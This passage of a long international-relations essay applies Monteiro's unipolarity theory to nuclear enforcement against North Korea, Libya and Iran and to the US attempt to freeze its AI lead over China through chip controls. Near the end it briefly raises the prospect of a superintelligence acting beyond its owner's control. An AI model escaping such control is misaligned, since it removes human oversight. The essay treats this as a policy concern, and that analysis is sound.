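Monteiro argues that when a hostile state gets nuclear weapons, it reduces the unipole's leverage, may set off a regional arms race and is nearly impossible to undo. The last reason probably matters most. A superpower can lift sanctions or bring troops home if a policy fails, but only one state has ever dismantled nuclear bombs it had built itself. South Africa took apart six around 1990, when Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola and the white government was preparing to give up its monopoly on power, and nobody had attacked it to make it disarm. A unipole that wants to stop a programme therefore has to act before there is a weapon, when it knows least about what the other government is doing.

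The weak state keeps trying to arm for much the same reason. A finished weapon would protect its government whoever won the next American election, and in disputes unrelated to nuclear weapons, while a promise from Washington would not protect it very well in either case.

### North Korea: a freeze that lasted eight years

In September 1990, the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, went to Pyongyang to say that Moscow would recognise South Korea. By later accounts, his North Korean counterpart replied that the North would then no longer feel bound by its promises not to build nuclear weapons. The programme dated from the 1960s, so the loss of a patron can't have started it. But in this reply a weak government linked the bomb to that loss while it was happening, which is the sort of evidence Monteiro's theory needs. The threat may have been a bluff, though, and North Korea still had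 its alliance with China.

In 1992, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, found signs that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared. In the spring of 1994, North Korea unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon. The rods held enough plutonium for perhaps five or six bombs. The Pentagon drew up a plan to bomb the site. American officials thought the strike would work, but they feared that North Korea would respond by attacking the South, whose capital lies within artillery range of the border. They estimated that casualties in such a war could reach hundreds of thousands. In June, former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang and came back with a North Korean offer to freeze the programme.

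Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea shut the reactor and let inspectors watch it. In return, the United States promised two power reactors of a type less suited to making bombs, 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year until the first reactor was running, and formal assurances that it would not use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against North Korea.

The freeze at Yongbyon held for eight years, and North Korea never finished two larger reactors that could have made plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. But in the late 1990s it secretly began buying equipment to enrich uranium, with help from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. The Americans were also late with the new reactors. Contractors poured the first concrete in August 2002, a year before the project was due to be finished. That October, American officials confronted North Korea about enrichment. The United States and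 its partners stopped shipping oil, and North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested its first bomb in October 2006.

Monteiro links this breakout to the American turn to offensive dominance in late 2001. The restart of plutonium production fits that explanation, but the secret enrichment began while the United States was, by his own dating, still defending the status quo in East Asia. North Korea may have been hedging against a change in American policy, as the theory would expect. It may also never have meant to keep the bargain, which would have produced the same behaviour.

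In the roundtable by Wohlforth and colleagues, Monteiro attributes North Korea's success to its great ability to hurt South Korea in a war. This is persuasive, but it fits poorly with his categories. He counts the North Korea of the 1990s as a minor power, unable to deter the unipole, yet its artillery seems to have deterred it twelve years before North Korea's first nuclear test.

### Libya: disarmament and its aftermath

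Muammar Gaddafi had wanted a bomb since the 1970s but made little progress. In the 1990s, his government began buying centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from Khan's network. It also wanted to escape the sanctions over the 1988 bombing of an airliner above Lockerbie, Scotland. In 1999, it handed over two suspects and began secret talks with the United States and Britain. Libyan officials offered to discuss their weapons in March 2003, just before the invasion of Iraq. In October, Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and on 19 December Gaddafi's government announced that it would give up the programme.

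Monteiro attributes Libya's decision to give up its nuclear programme to the implicit threat of military action after Iraq. The timing supports him, since American soldiers had captured Saddam Hussein six days before the announcement. But talks had already been under way for four years, and Washington had signalled that it would settle for a change of policy and leave Gaddafi in office. Without that signal, a threat might have pushed Gaddafi to arm faster, as Monteiro thinks happened with North Korea. Libya also had less to give up, since most of its centrifuges were still in crates.

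The bargain worked for about seven years. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. In February 2011, Libyans rose against Gaddafi. As his troops closed in on the rebel city of Benghazi, the UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians. By April, however, the American, British and French leaders were writing that Libya had no future with him in power. NATO aircraft attacked his forces for seven months, and rebels killed him in October.

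Gaddafi's old nuclear programme was not a reason for the intervention, and he might not have had a usable weapon by 2011 even if he had kept it. But North Korea's foreign ministry said within days of the first air strikes that the 2003 bargain had been a way of disarming Libya before attacking it. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, mocked Gaddafi that same week for packing up his equipment and shipping it to the West.

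In his 2013 prospectus, Monteiro used North Korea and Iran to illustrate how dominance affects nuclear programmes. Libya would have been the better test of whether complying makes a government safe, but his brief account of it in the roundtable ends with the country's disarmament.

### Iran up to June 2025

Iran's nuclear programme began under the Shah in the 1950s. Monteiro gives three reasons why it gained new momentum around the end of the Cold War: Khamenei replaced a supreme leader who had opposed nuclear weapons, the Gulf War exposed Iraq's secret nuclear programme, and American forces stayed in the region afterwards. He considers the American presence the most important. But Iraq had invaded Iran in 1980 and used chemical weapons against it, so Iran had good reason to fear an Iraqi bomb regardless of the number of superpowers.

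Monteiro also writes that the 2003 invasion of Iraq led Iran and North Korea to speed up their nuclear programs. For Iran this is only half right. It expanded enrichment, but American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that it had halted warhead design, the most incriminating part of its work, in the autumn of 2003. Within a year of Baghdad's fall, North Korea had announced that it had the bomb and Libya had disarmed. So if wars of enforcement encourage other weak states to arm, they clearly don't have that effect on all of them.

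After a decade of sanctions, sabotage and negotiation, Iran agreed in 2015 to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, to stockpile no more than 300 kilograms of it and to accept close inspection. In 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying, Donald Trump took the United States out of the agreement and brought back the sanctions. Iran began breaking the limits a year later, and by 2021 it was enriching to 60 percent. A weapon normally needs about 90 percent, but most of the enrichment work is done by the time uranium reaches 60.

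On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day, and inspectors planned to visit it on the 13th, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). But Israel attacked on the 13th, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet. The United States bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on the 22nd, and a ceasefire followed two days later. Vice President JD Vance said Washington did not want regime change, though Trump then raised the idea online.

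### The war of 2026

The bombing heavily damaged buildings but apparently did little damage to the uranium. In November 2025, Iran let inspectors into several undamaged sites but not the bombed ones. Вестник Кавказа's *Ядерные объекты Ирана посетили инспекторы МАГАТЭ* reported that the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, thought nearly all the enriched uranium had probably survived.

Talks resumed early in 2026. According to officials cited in i24NEWS's *Iran to propose to US a temporary halt to uranium enrichment*, the United States demanded that Iran dismantle the three sites, hand over its enriched uranium and accept a permanent deal. Iranian officials were preparing to offer a suspension of most nuclear work for three to five years, dilution of the uranium in phases and access for inspectors. Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff, later described a softer American position, in which Iran would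 halt enrichment for ten years in return for cooperation on energy. According to Радио Свобода's *Уиткофф*, he said Iran refused this and boasted of having enough uranium for eleven bombs. The accounts may describe different stages of the talks. The last round took place on 26 February.

Two days later, American and Israeli strikes killed Khamenei. By the test in the previous section, the demands came close to enforcement, because Iran's government could have met them and stayed in power, with its territory and alignment intact. But the war was an attempt to change the regime, whatever its other aims, because it opened by killing Iran's leader and Trump told Iranians that day to take over their government once the bombing was finished. His officials soon backed away from this, and in June he claimed he had never cared about regime change, but in September he again urged Iranians to rise up.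 The nuclear programme remained a stated reason for the war throughout.

A ceasefire began in April, and in June the two governments signed a memorandum. Under it, Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July after Iran attacked ships in the Strait of Hormuz, and American forces struck Iran again in September. By 21 November, talks had stalled over the uranium, according to webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026). In early December, the United States was blockading Iran's ports, and ships were still being attacked in the strait.

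It is hard to say what remains of the nuclear programme. Grossi told the Security Council on 28 October that the IAEA had seen no attempt since June 2025 to repair or rebuild any damaged site, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). This undercuts Trump's claim, made four days before the war, that Iran had restarted the programme, although it doesn't rule out work elsewhere. The IAEA last estimated Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched to 60 percent at 440.9 kilograms, enough for up to ten weapons if enriched further, but that figure dates from 13 June 2025. The agency also doesn't know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is.

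Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September but have seen none of the bombed sites. In a report of 13 November, described in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the IAEA wrote that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. This is not evidence that Iran did so. The agency's board had referred Iran to the Security Council in September, for the first time in twenty years. Iran says it will keep inspectors out of the damaged sites until the war is over for good, and one of its deputy foreign ministers suspects that the real aim of a visit would be to check how well American weapons worked.

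The June 2025 strikes probably set back Iran's nuclear programme, but they also left the attackers knowing less about it. Inspectors could count the uranium before the strikes. Debs and Monteiro's argument about secrecy implies that this loss of information makes another attack on mere suspicion more likely.

### What the war says about the theory

Monteiro wrote in 2011 that Iran would probably keep pursuing a nuclear capability and that the United States would use force against it if necessary. That forecast has held up well. Russia and China condemned the attack but didn't fight for Iran, as he would have expected. In one respect the war fits his theory better than the invasion of Iraq did, because Iran did have enriched uranium, while the weapons Iraq was accused of having didn't exist.

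But the war was also a choice. George W. Bush declined to help Israel bomb Iran in 2008, Barack Obama negotiated, and Trump attacked, which is the pattern Wohlforth's view predicts. However, an attack looked less risky by then than it had in 2008. Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, and damaged Iran's air defences in 2024, and Iran's ally in Syria had fallen that December.

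The war with Iran was expensive. Iran could not reach the United States, but it could close a strait that carries much of the world's oil, and CBS News' *Live Updates* reported that oil prices in December were well over 30 percent above their pre-war level. The Pentagon estimated its spending on the war at $48.3 billion by November. Monteiro recommended defensive accommodation partly because wars with minor powers cost the United States little, but this war suggests that a capable minor power can make them expensive even without a nuclear weapon. Iran's ability to make the war expensive did not deter the attack, perhaps because Washington didn't expect Iran to use it so effectively.

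Israel may also have helped draw the United States into war with Iran. It struck first in 2025, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu lobbied Trump for a joint attack in 2026. Brooks and colleagues argued that clear cases of an ally dragging its protector into war are nearly impossible to find. They could reply that Israel has no defence treaty with the United States, and that Trump went ahead after several of his own advisers had warned him about the plan. The 2025 war still looks like a fairly good candidate for such a case.

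### Has having one superpower spread the bomb?

In the same roundtable, Beckley objects that no country had started a new nuclear weapons programme since unipolarity began in 1991. If lacking a patron drives weak states to seek the bomb, some should have started programmes after losing theirs. He thinks local threats matter more, and notes that American fears of proliferation may have been greater during the Cold War.

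Monteiro replied that most if not all recalcitrant states already had active programmes by then, so hardly any were left to start one. That answers the point about new programmes, but it also means that unipolarity didn't cause the old ones and at most gave governments a reason to continue them.

Evidence from Syria has since weakened Beckley's claim. In September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the Syrian desert that the IAEA later judged very likely to have been a nuclear reactor. American officials said that North Korea had helped build it and that construction had begun in 2001. Syria had lost its Soviet patron a decade before that, but its main enemy was Israel, a nuclear-armed neighbour, so the case also fits his argument about local threats. Bush had refused an Israeli request to bomb the site. His intelligence agencies were sure it was a reactor but much less sure that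 it was part of a weapons programme, and after Iraq he wanted better evidence.

In *Nuclear Politics* (2017), Debs and Monteiro argue that a state needs both a motive and an opportunity to get the bomb. The motive is a serious threat that no ally reliably covers. The opportunity depends on whether the state or a protector is strong enough to keep enemies from attacking before the bomb is finished. A weak state without a protector has a strong motive but little opportunity. Unipolarity could therefore make such states want the bomb more but get it less often, in which case Beckley and Monteiro are both partly right.

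The record is consistent with this. Ten states have built nuclear weapons, nine of them in the 46 years before 1991 and only North Korea in the 35 years since. American enforcement isn't the only reason for the slowdown. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and controls on nuclear exports also made the bomb harder to get, and many of the countries best able to build one were American allies. But only one of the five weak states in the table built a bomb.

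| State | Main pressure on its programme | Nuclear weapon? | What happened to its government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | War in 1991, then inspections and sanctions | No | American-led forces overthrew it in 2003 |
| Libya | Sanctions, secret talks and fear of attack | No, gave up the programme in 2003 | Rebels overthrew it in 2011 with NATO air support |
| Syria | Israeli air strike in 2007 | No | Rebels overthrew it in 2024 |
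| North Korea | Threats in 1994, the Agreed Framework, sanctions | Yes, first test in 2006 | Still in power |
| Iran | Sanctions, the 2015 agreement, strikes in 2025 and 2026 | None known by December 2026 | Still in power, though strikes killed its leader |

Enforcement has mostly worked if the aim is to keep the number of nuclear states down, but it has also contributed to two large wars. Unfortunately, the last column of the table also suggests to the next government deciding whether to build a bomb that having one would protect it. That lesson is partly false, since a bomb wouldn't have been much use to Bashar al-Assad against Syrian rebels, but a frightened ruler may overlook this.

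The next countries to consider nuclear weapons may be US partners that have begun to doubt American protection. In August 2026, Saudi Arabia and Turkey signed a defence pact with nuclear-armed Pakistan. In Fakti.bg's *Leaders in Doha warn of a deadlock in the war*, the Turkish foreign minister traces the idea for the pact to Washington's shift of attention away from the Middle East before the war. This fits the worry of Brooks and colleagues better than Monteiro's.

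### Can an enforcer reassure a state it has disarmed?

Written promises to leave a disarmed state alone have a poor record. Neither the Agreed Framework nor the 2015 agreement was a treaty ratified by the Senate, and in both cases a new president was hostile to what his predecessor had signed. Ratification would help a little, but presidents can also withdraw from treaties, as Bush did in 2002 from the one limiting missile defences. Ukraine handed over the Soviet warheads on its territory after Russia, the United States and Britain promised in 1994 to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later. Russia broke that promise, not the United States, but a government considering a similar promise will remember how little it protected Ukraine.

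A patron could make the promise harder to break. When the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba in 1962, President Kennedy said that the United States would not invade the island, and the pledge lasted for the rest of the Cold War. Moscow had strong reason to hold Washington to it. Under unipolarity, no other state can act as such a patron, which is probably the best support these cases give to Monteiro's claim about extreme self-help.

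The disarmed state could instead keep some way to respond if the other side breaks the deal. Iran, for example, could dilute its uranium but keep it in the country, and enrich it again if sanctions returned. The June memorandum moved in this direction, since dilution and a sanctions waiver can both be reversed. This may also be why Iran cares so much about where the uranium is. A deputy foreign minister called shipping it to the United States a "non-starter" in Associated Press' *Iranian official says US ‘maximalist’ demands stall face-to-face talks* (2026), and in November Iran's security chief again ruled out sending it abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

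The steps that make a weak state feel safer also alarm the enforcer. After sanctions returned in 2018, Iran responded by enriching more uranium, and to higher levels. It hoped this would bring the United States back to the nuclear agreement, but it was bombed instead.

Even an agreement that both sides keep covers only the dispute it was written to settle. NATO attacked Libya over its treatment of protesters and rebels, which the 2003 agreement did not cover. Venezuela, one of Monteiro's recalcitrant states, had no nuclear weapons programme to give up, and American forces seized its president in January 2026. No superpower can credibly rule out every future reason for using force, so a government without a deterrent could be attacked for any of them.

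An enforcer can still make compliance look safer by not attacking during negotiations and by sticking to one set of demands. Such reassurance worked for about eight years in North Korea, seven in Libya, and a little over two in Iran, from the start of the 2015 agreement's main provisions to the American withdrawal. There is little of it now. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said on 4 December that his government had never walked away from negotiations and that "it was the other side that breached its commitments", according to The American Conservative's *Iran War Day 280*. The same day Trump, who had already said that he no longer needed an agreement, said that new Israeli strikes on Iran would "make sense".

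## What freezing a lead in AI would involve

A lead in artificial intelligence shrinks whenever the leader stops advancing and the follower doesn't. An AI leader, meaning a state whose AI capabilities exceed all others' by a margin that matters militarily or economically, could therefore freeze its lead only by continuing to advance, holding its rivals back, or both. By contrast, a border stays where it is until somebody moves it, and a government without nuclear weapons stays without them until it builds some.

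The United States is the obvious candidate to try freezing a lead in AI in 2026, and China is the rival it has tried to hold back. China has nuclear weapons, so it is a major power in Monteiro's sense, and Washington can't treat China's data centres the way it treated Iran's enrichment plants. The most relevant part of his theory is therefore his advice to accept the economic growth of major powers.

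### A lead of a few months

In May 2026, Edwards and Emberson of the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best models by about four months. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute put two leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

Neither figure measures the whole lead. A company can use its best model internally for months before releasing it, which hides part of the American lead and perhaps some Chinese progress. Developers can also tune a model to do well on public tests, so a follower may look closer than it is. And a country with fewer chips may have a nearly equal model but be able to run far fewer copies.

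How much a four-month lag matters depends on the speed of progress. Suppose we measure AI by the longest task it can complete. If that length doubles every year, a rival four months behind can handle tasks about 80 percent as long as the leader's. If it doubles every four months, the rival's tasks are only half as long. A leader could therefore keep the gap at exactly four months and still pull further ahead in capability if progress sped up. A government that wants to freeze its lead has to decide whether to hold constant the number of months or the difference in what the two sides can do.

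### Chips

Training an advanced model takes many thousands of specialised chips, and serving it to millions of users takes more. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best ones, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. TSMC needs machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells, and the Netherlands has kept ASML from selling the most advanced ones to China. Because there are so few suppliers, chips are probably the easiest part of AI for a leader to control. A rival short of chips can still buy them, smuggle them, rent time on them in another country or learn to make its own.

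In September 2022, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that it was no longer enough to stay a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as advanced chips, and that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible". Taken literally, this goes beyond defensive dominance, which would preserve the distribution of power by holding the lead at its existing size. Making the lead as large as possible changes that distribution in the leader's favour.

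The first big controls came three weeks later and covered advanced chips, computers and chipmaking, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The bureau, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, revised them a year later. In January 2025, just before Biden left office, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere.

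### Two years of changing rules

In April 2025, Donald Trump's administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to stay within American limits, but it reversed that decision three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In May, it announced that it wouldn't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended for one year a rule that extended its controls to affiliates of companies on its restricted lists.

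In December 2025, Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is much more powerful than the H20 but isn't Nvidia's best chip. In January 2026 the bureau, which had presumed it would refuse such sales, began reviewing them case by case. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), sellers had to have the chips tested in the United States, and buyers had to screen their own customers. Sellers also couldn't ship more than half as many of a chip to China and Macau as they shipped to American customers for use in the United States. Of these rules, this cap comes closest to a literal freeze, because it sets a maximum ratio of Chinese to American purchases for each type of chip.

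By 11 May 2026, the bureau had approved the sale of 879,868 H200-class chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to a congressional report described in WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Nvidia and its competitor AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million. Few of the approved chips reached China at first. In July, a senior Commerce official told Congress that H200 exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

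Part of the reason was that China didn't want to depend on them. According to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, Beijing restricted imports of the H200, and by November about 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia did sell China $2.4 billion worth of the H200 and related chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November, it said it had stopped shipping them and didn't explain why. A leader can therefore offer a rival a limited amount of technology and find that the rival would rather build its own.

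Chinese companies could also rent access to chips they were not allowed to own. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced American chips as data centres there rented computing power to Chinese customers. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had earlier advised that such rentals fell outside export controls, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

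The bureau closed most of this gap in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires suppliers to have a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that rents large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold equals roughly 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate repeated in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule can also cover chips already in a data centre if it starts renting them to such companies, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

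The same bureau that now wants to review the rental of 750 chips had approved the sale of over a thousand times as many under the H200 policy. The two policies don't strictly contradict each other, because the November rule requires a licence rather than imposing a ban, and it also covers newer chips that China can't buy. But together they make it hard to say what lead Washington is trying to keep.

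The timing also suggests that domestic politics mattered. The rule came days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down amid allegations of an affair with an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company whose computing power Chinese firms use remotely. The Commerce Department's own announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. Taliaferro's complaint that Monteiro leaves out what happens inside the American government applies at least as well here as to Iraq.

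The November rule extends beyond China, adding a licence requirement for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The bureau says it may impose import restrictions or tighter controls on countries that tolerate evasion. To slow one major power, the leader therefore has to police the trade of several states that have no quarrel with it and are not recalcitrant minor powers.

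### Weights, methods and people

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them gets the finished model without paying to train it. A rival can steal the weights of a secret model, download those of an open one, or train its own model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had seen signs of distillation by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The leader can protect its companies' computers, stop them from publishing weights and make them check who their customers are, but none of these steps can recover weights that someone has already copied.

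American policy on weights has loosened, while policy on chips has gone back and forth. The AI Diffusion Rule would have put the weights of the most advanced unpublished models under export control. When the bureau formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, it also removed the control on weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Stealing weights is still a crime, but the government has largely left guarding them to the companies that own them.

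Research methods are even harder to hold back. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and American export controls don't apply to published research. Companies have become more secretive since then. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it didn't disclose the model's size or training method. A government could go further and classify AI research, as the United States did with nuclear weapon design after 1945. That would slow the leader's own researchers too, and it might not work for long. Spies helped the Soviet Union test an atomic bomb four years after Hiroshima.

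Researchers also take methods with them when they move. A rival can hire the leader's researchers or persuade its own citizens to come home, and the leader can respond with better pay, easier immigration or limits on whom its citizens may work for. The 2022 controls imposed one such limit by requiring Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips.

A leader that depends on foreign researchers has to be careful with such restrictions. In its *Global AI Talent Tracker*, the think tank MacroPolo found that 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. Treating the larger group as a security risk could send some of them to the rival. The United States made this mistake with Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist in California whom it suspected of communism. After holding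 him for five years, it let him go in 1955 to China, where he helped found its missile programme.

### Military uses and the talks with China

The leader would also want to stay ahead in using AI for war, such as for finding targets, planning operations or attacking computer networks. A rival can catch up by adapting civilian models and by watching how the leader fights. The leader can keep its military systems secret and refuse to sell chips to the rival's armed forces, but it is hard to keep those forces from using what the rival's companies have. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD were among the companies with approved purchases of H200 chips, and the Defense Department has identified all four as having ties to the Chinese military.

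Rivals can also agree to limit some uses of AI. In September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for serious incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical accounts from both governments, though the American one calls the subject "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The two countries would "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due in November, but neither account includes limits on what either side may build or sell.

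Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the 19th, the day the new chip rule took effect. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI shouldn't act autonomously in major military actions. According to the vaguer Chinese account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

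Bessent's version, if both governments hold to it, goes further than Biden and Xi's 2024 agreement, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. It would be hard to verify, since much the same software can recommend a target to an officer or attack it without an officer's involvement. The talks may make an accident less likely, but they don't address China's complaint about chips. Bessent said after the summit that the chip restrictions were the right ones and that older Nvidia chips needed no further limits.

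### Is it containment?

Monteiro uses the term "economic containment" for holding back another major power's growth, and he expects it to provoke balancing. In the roundtable by Wohlforth and colleagues, he adds that the target would build up its conventional forces to make the unipole's policy riskier and more expensive to continue. If future growth depends heavily on AI, freezing a lead in it is nearly the opposite of the defensive accommodation he recommends.

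Layne, though critical of American primacy, thinks the target of containment would do better to wait. Containment works slowly, many things can derail it, and he doubts it could threaten a major power's survival when economies are so interdependent. Monteiro agreed that containment is difficult but thought a state should balance at once instead of watching its position decline. American policy since 2025 gives Layne some support. The United States let China buy the H20 chip again after three months, never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, and allowed sales of the H200 within a year. But waiting is a worse choice in AI, where the leader might use its current models to build the next ones faster.

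American officials of both parties deny that the controls are containment. Janet Yellen, Biden's treasury secretary, said in 2023 that such measures weren't meant to stifle China's economic and technological modernisation. Bessent says the aim is to "de-risk, not to decouple". The November rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or videos, because the bureau doesn't think they pose the same threat to national security. On this view, a control that only keeps AI out of weapons protects the military status quo and leaves China free to grow, as defensive accommodation requires.

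The view is consistent, but the November rule doesn't fit it very well. The rule applies to any company headquartered in China, whatever it does, and the bureau says it wants to make it harder for these companies to train advanced models. The rule's defenders could fairly reply that nobody knows how to build a powerful model that is useful to a bank but useless to an army. But if that is true, a control strict enough to keep powerful models from the army also keeps them from the bank, and for the most capable models, military limits amount to containment. Selling H200s while withholding newer chips is a compromise that lets Chinese companies grow while staying behind their American competitors, so it seems fairest to call it partial containment.

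Whether partial containment threatens China's future depends on how important AI becomes. China can fall behind in AI and still grow if AI remains one industry among many, but even a modest lag could look dangerous if AI comes to drive most growth and most military power. Monteiro's theory can't settle this, because he leaves forecasts of economic and technological strength to economists. American officials who describe AI as decisive for the century unintentionally give Beijing a reason to see the controls as a threat. According to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, Zhu Feng of Nanjing University said after the Shenzhen meeting that it wouldn't change America's choice to compete strategically with China.

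The chip controls also differ from the demands on North Korea and Iran because China can do nothing to comply with them. North Korea could shut down a reactor and receive fuel oil in return. The United States hasn't named a step that would end the chip controls, and it could hardly ask China to give up its ability in AI. A rival that isn't told what would satisfy the leader learns to look for leverage, and China has won some relief by bargaining. The United States suspended the affiliates rule as part of a trade truce in which China suspended new limits on its rare earth exports.

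### Where the theory stops

A lead in AI doesn't by itself make a state a unipole. In Monteiro's view, the American nuclear monopoly of 1945–49 didn't make the United States one either. His theory applies to an AI leader only if it is also the only great power. If China is already a great power, as Layne argues, the theory barely covers how China and the United States would compete.

The theory also assumes that states control their own power. A government that doesn't fully control its country's lead in AI can fail to freeze it. American companies own most of the leading models and chip designs, and they have interests of their own. Nvidia, for example, lobbied for months for permission to sell its H200 chip to China.

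At the other extreme, AI might make the leader so strong that Monteiro's theory would no longer apply. He wrote that this would happen if a unipole could control how all other states behave abroad, because it would then be a hegemon. An AI leader might gain that much control if other countries' armies, banks and power grids came to depend on systems that it could switch off. A lead of a few months would not give it nearly that much control.

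AI might help a state carry out a disarming first strike, meaning one that destroys an enemy's nuclear weapons before it can use them, by finding submarines and mobile missile launchers. Even a reliable first strike wouldn't give the leader control over everyone's foreign policy, though the two are sometimes treated as the same threshold. A state that can destroy another's missiles may still be unable to occupy or run it. A chance of success evidently isn't enough either, since Monteiro's 2011 article already credits the United States with a chance of such a strike against Russia, and he still called the world unipolar and Russia a major power.

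It would change the theory's predictions, though. A country whose arsenal no longer deterred the leader would become a minor power by Monteiro's definition, however large its economy, and no other state could protect it. China or Russia would then face the extreme self-help that he describes for Iraq and Iran, but with far greater means to respond. Either country might see the change coming and turn to sabotage or a preventive attack while its weapons still worked.

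## Whether other states would resist an AI leader, and by what means

No state has yet had an AI lead large enough to threaten a great power's survival, so nobody knows how rivals would respond to one. China has responded to the current American lead by bargaining hard over export controls and trying to do without American chips, but it is not known to have tried to destroy a data centre. Arguments about how states would respond to a larger lead rest on theory, comparisons with nuclear weapons and a few war games.

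Most of them concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people, or superintelligence, which would be far better than people at nearly all of it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss the fear that such AI would give one state a "decisive strategic advantage", allowing it to get its way in any dispute and keep that position indefinitely. They doubt that this is technically possible but think other governments might act on the fear anyway.

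### Why a laggard might not wait

In most technologies, a state that falls behind can copy the leader and hope to catch up. If AI systems take over AI research, though, a small lead could grow until no other state could close it. Other states would then depend on the leader's goodwill, and little could hold the leader to promises it made when they were closer to equal. Their missiles, spies and hackers might work today but fail against a more advanced leader in a few years. A government that believes all this has a reason to act soon.

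*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against racing to build superintelligence. A government might race because it expects superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage and thinks that states put their survival first. But a rival with the same beliefs has good reason to stop it, even at the risk of a great-power war.

A rival may also fear that the leader will lose control of its AI, and a promise to use AI with restraint doesn't remove that fear. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a superintelligence would threaten other states' survival whether or not its owner controlled it. Monteiro's theory doesn't include this motive, since nobody worried that an Iraqi bomb would act on its own.

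Hendrycks and colleagues point out that governments have considered preventive attacks before. By their account, the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to stop its rise, and the American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But the United States attacked neither country, even before the Soviet Union got the bomb in 1949 and China got it in 1964. These cases show that governments can be tempted to attack a rival before it gains a powerful weapon, but can also decide not to.

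The two-period model of preventive war shows when the temptation should win. This time the laggard decides whether to fight before the leader pulls away. The dispute is worth V today and F over all later years. The laggard would win a war today with probability q1 and a later war with probability q2. War costs the laggard cL and the leader cA. The laggard attacks if

q1·(V + F) − cL > V + q2·F + cA

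As before, the right side is the most the laggard can get by waiting. That is the whole prize today plus, later, whatever leaves the leader no worse off than a war would. In the table, V is 100, and the laggard's chance of winning falls from 50 to 5 percent if it waits.
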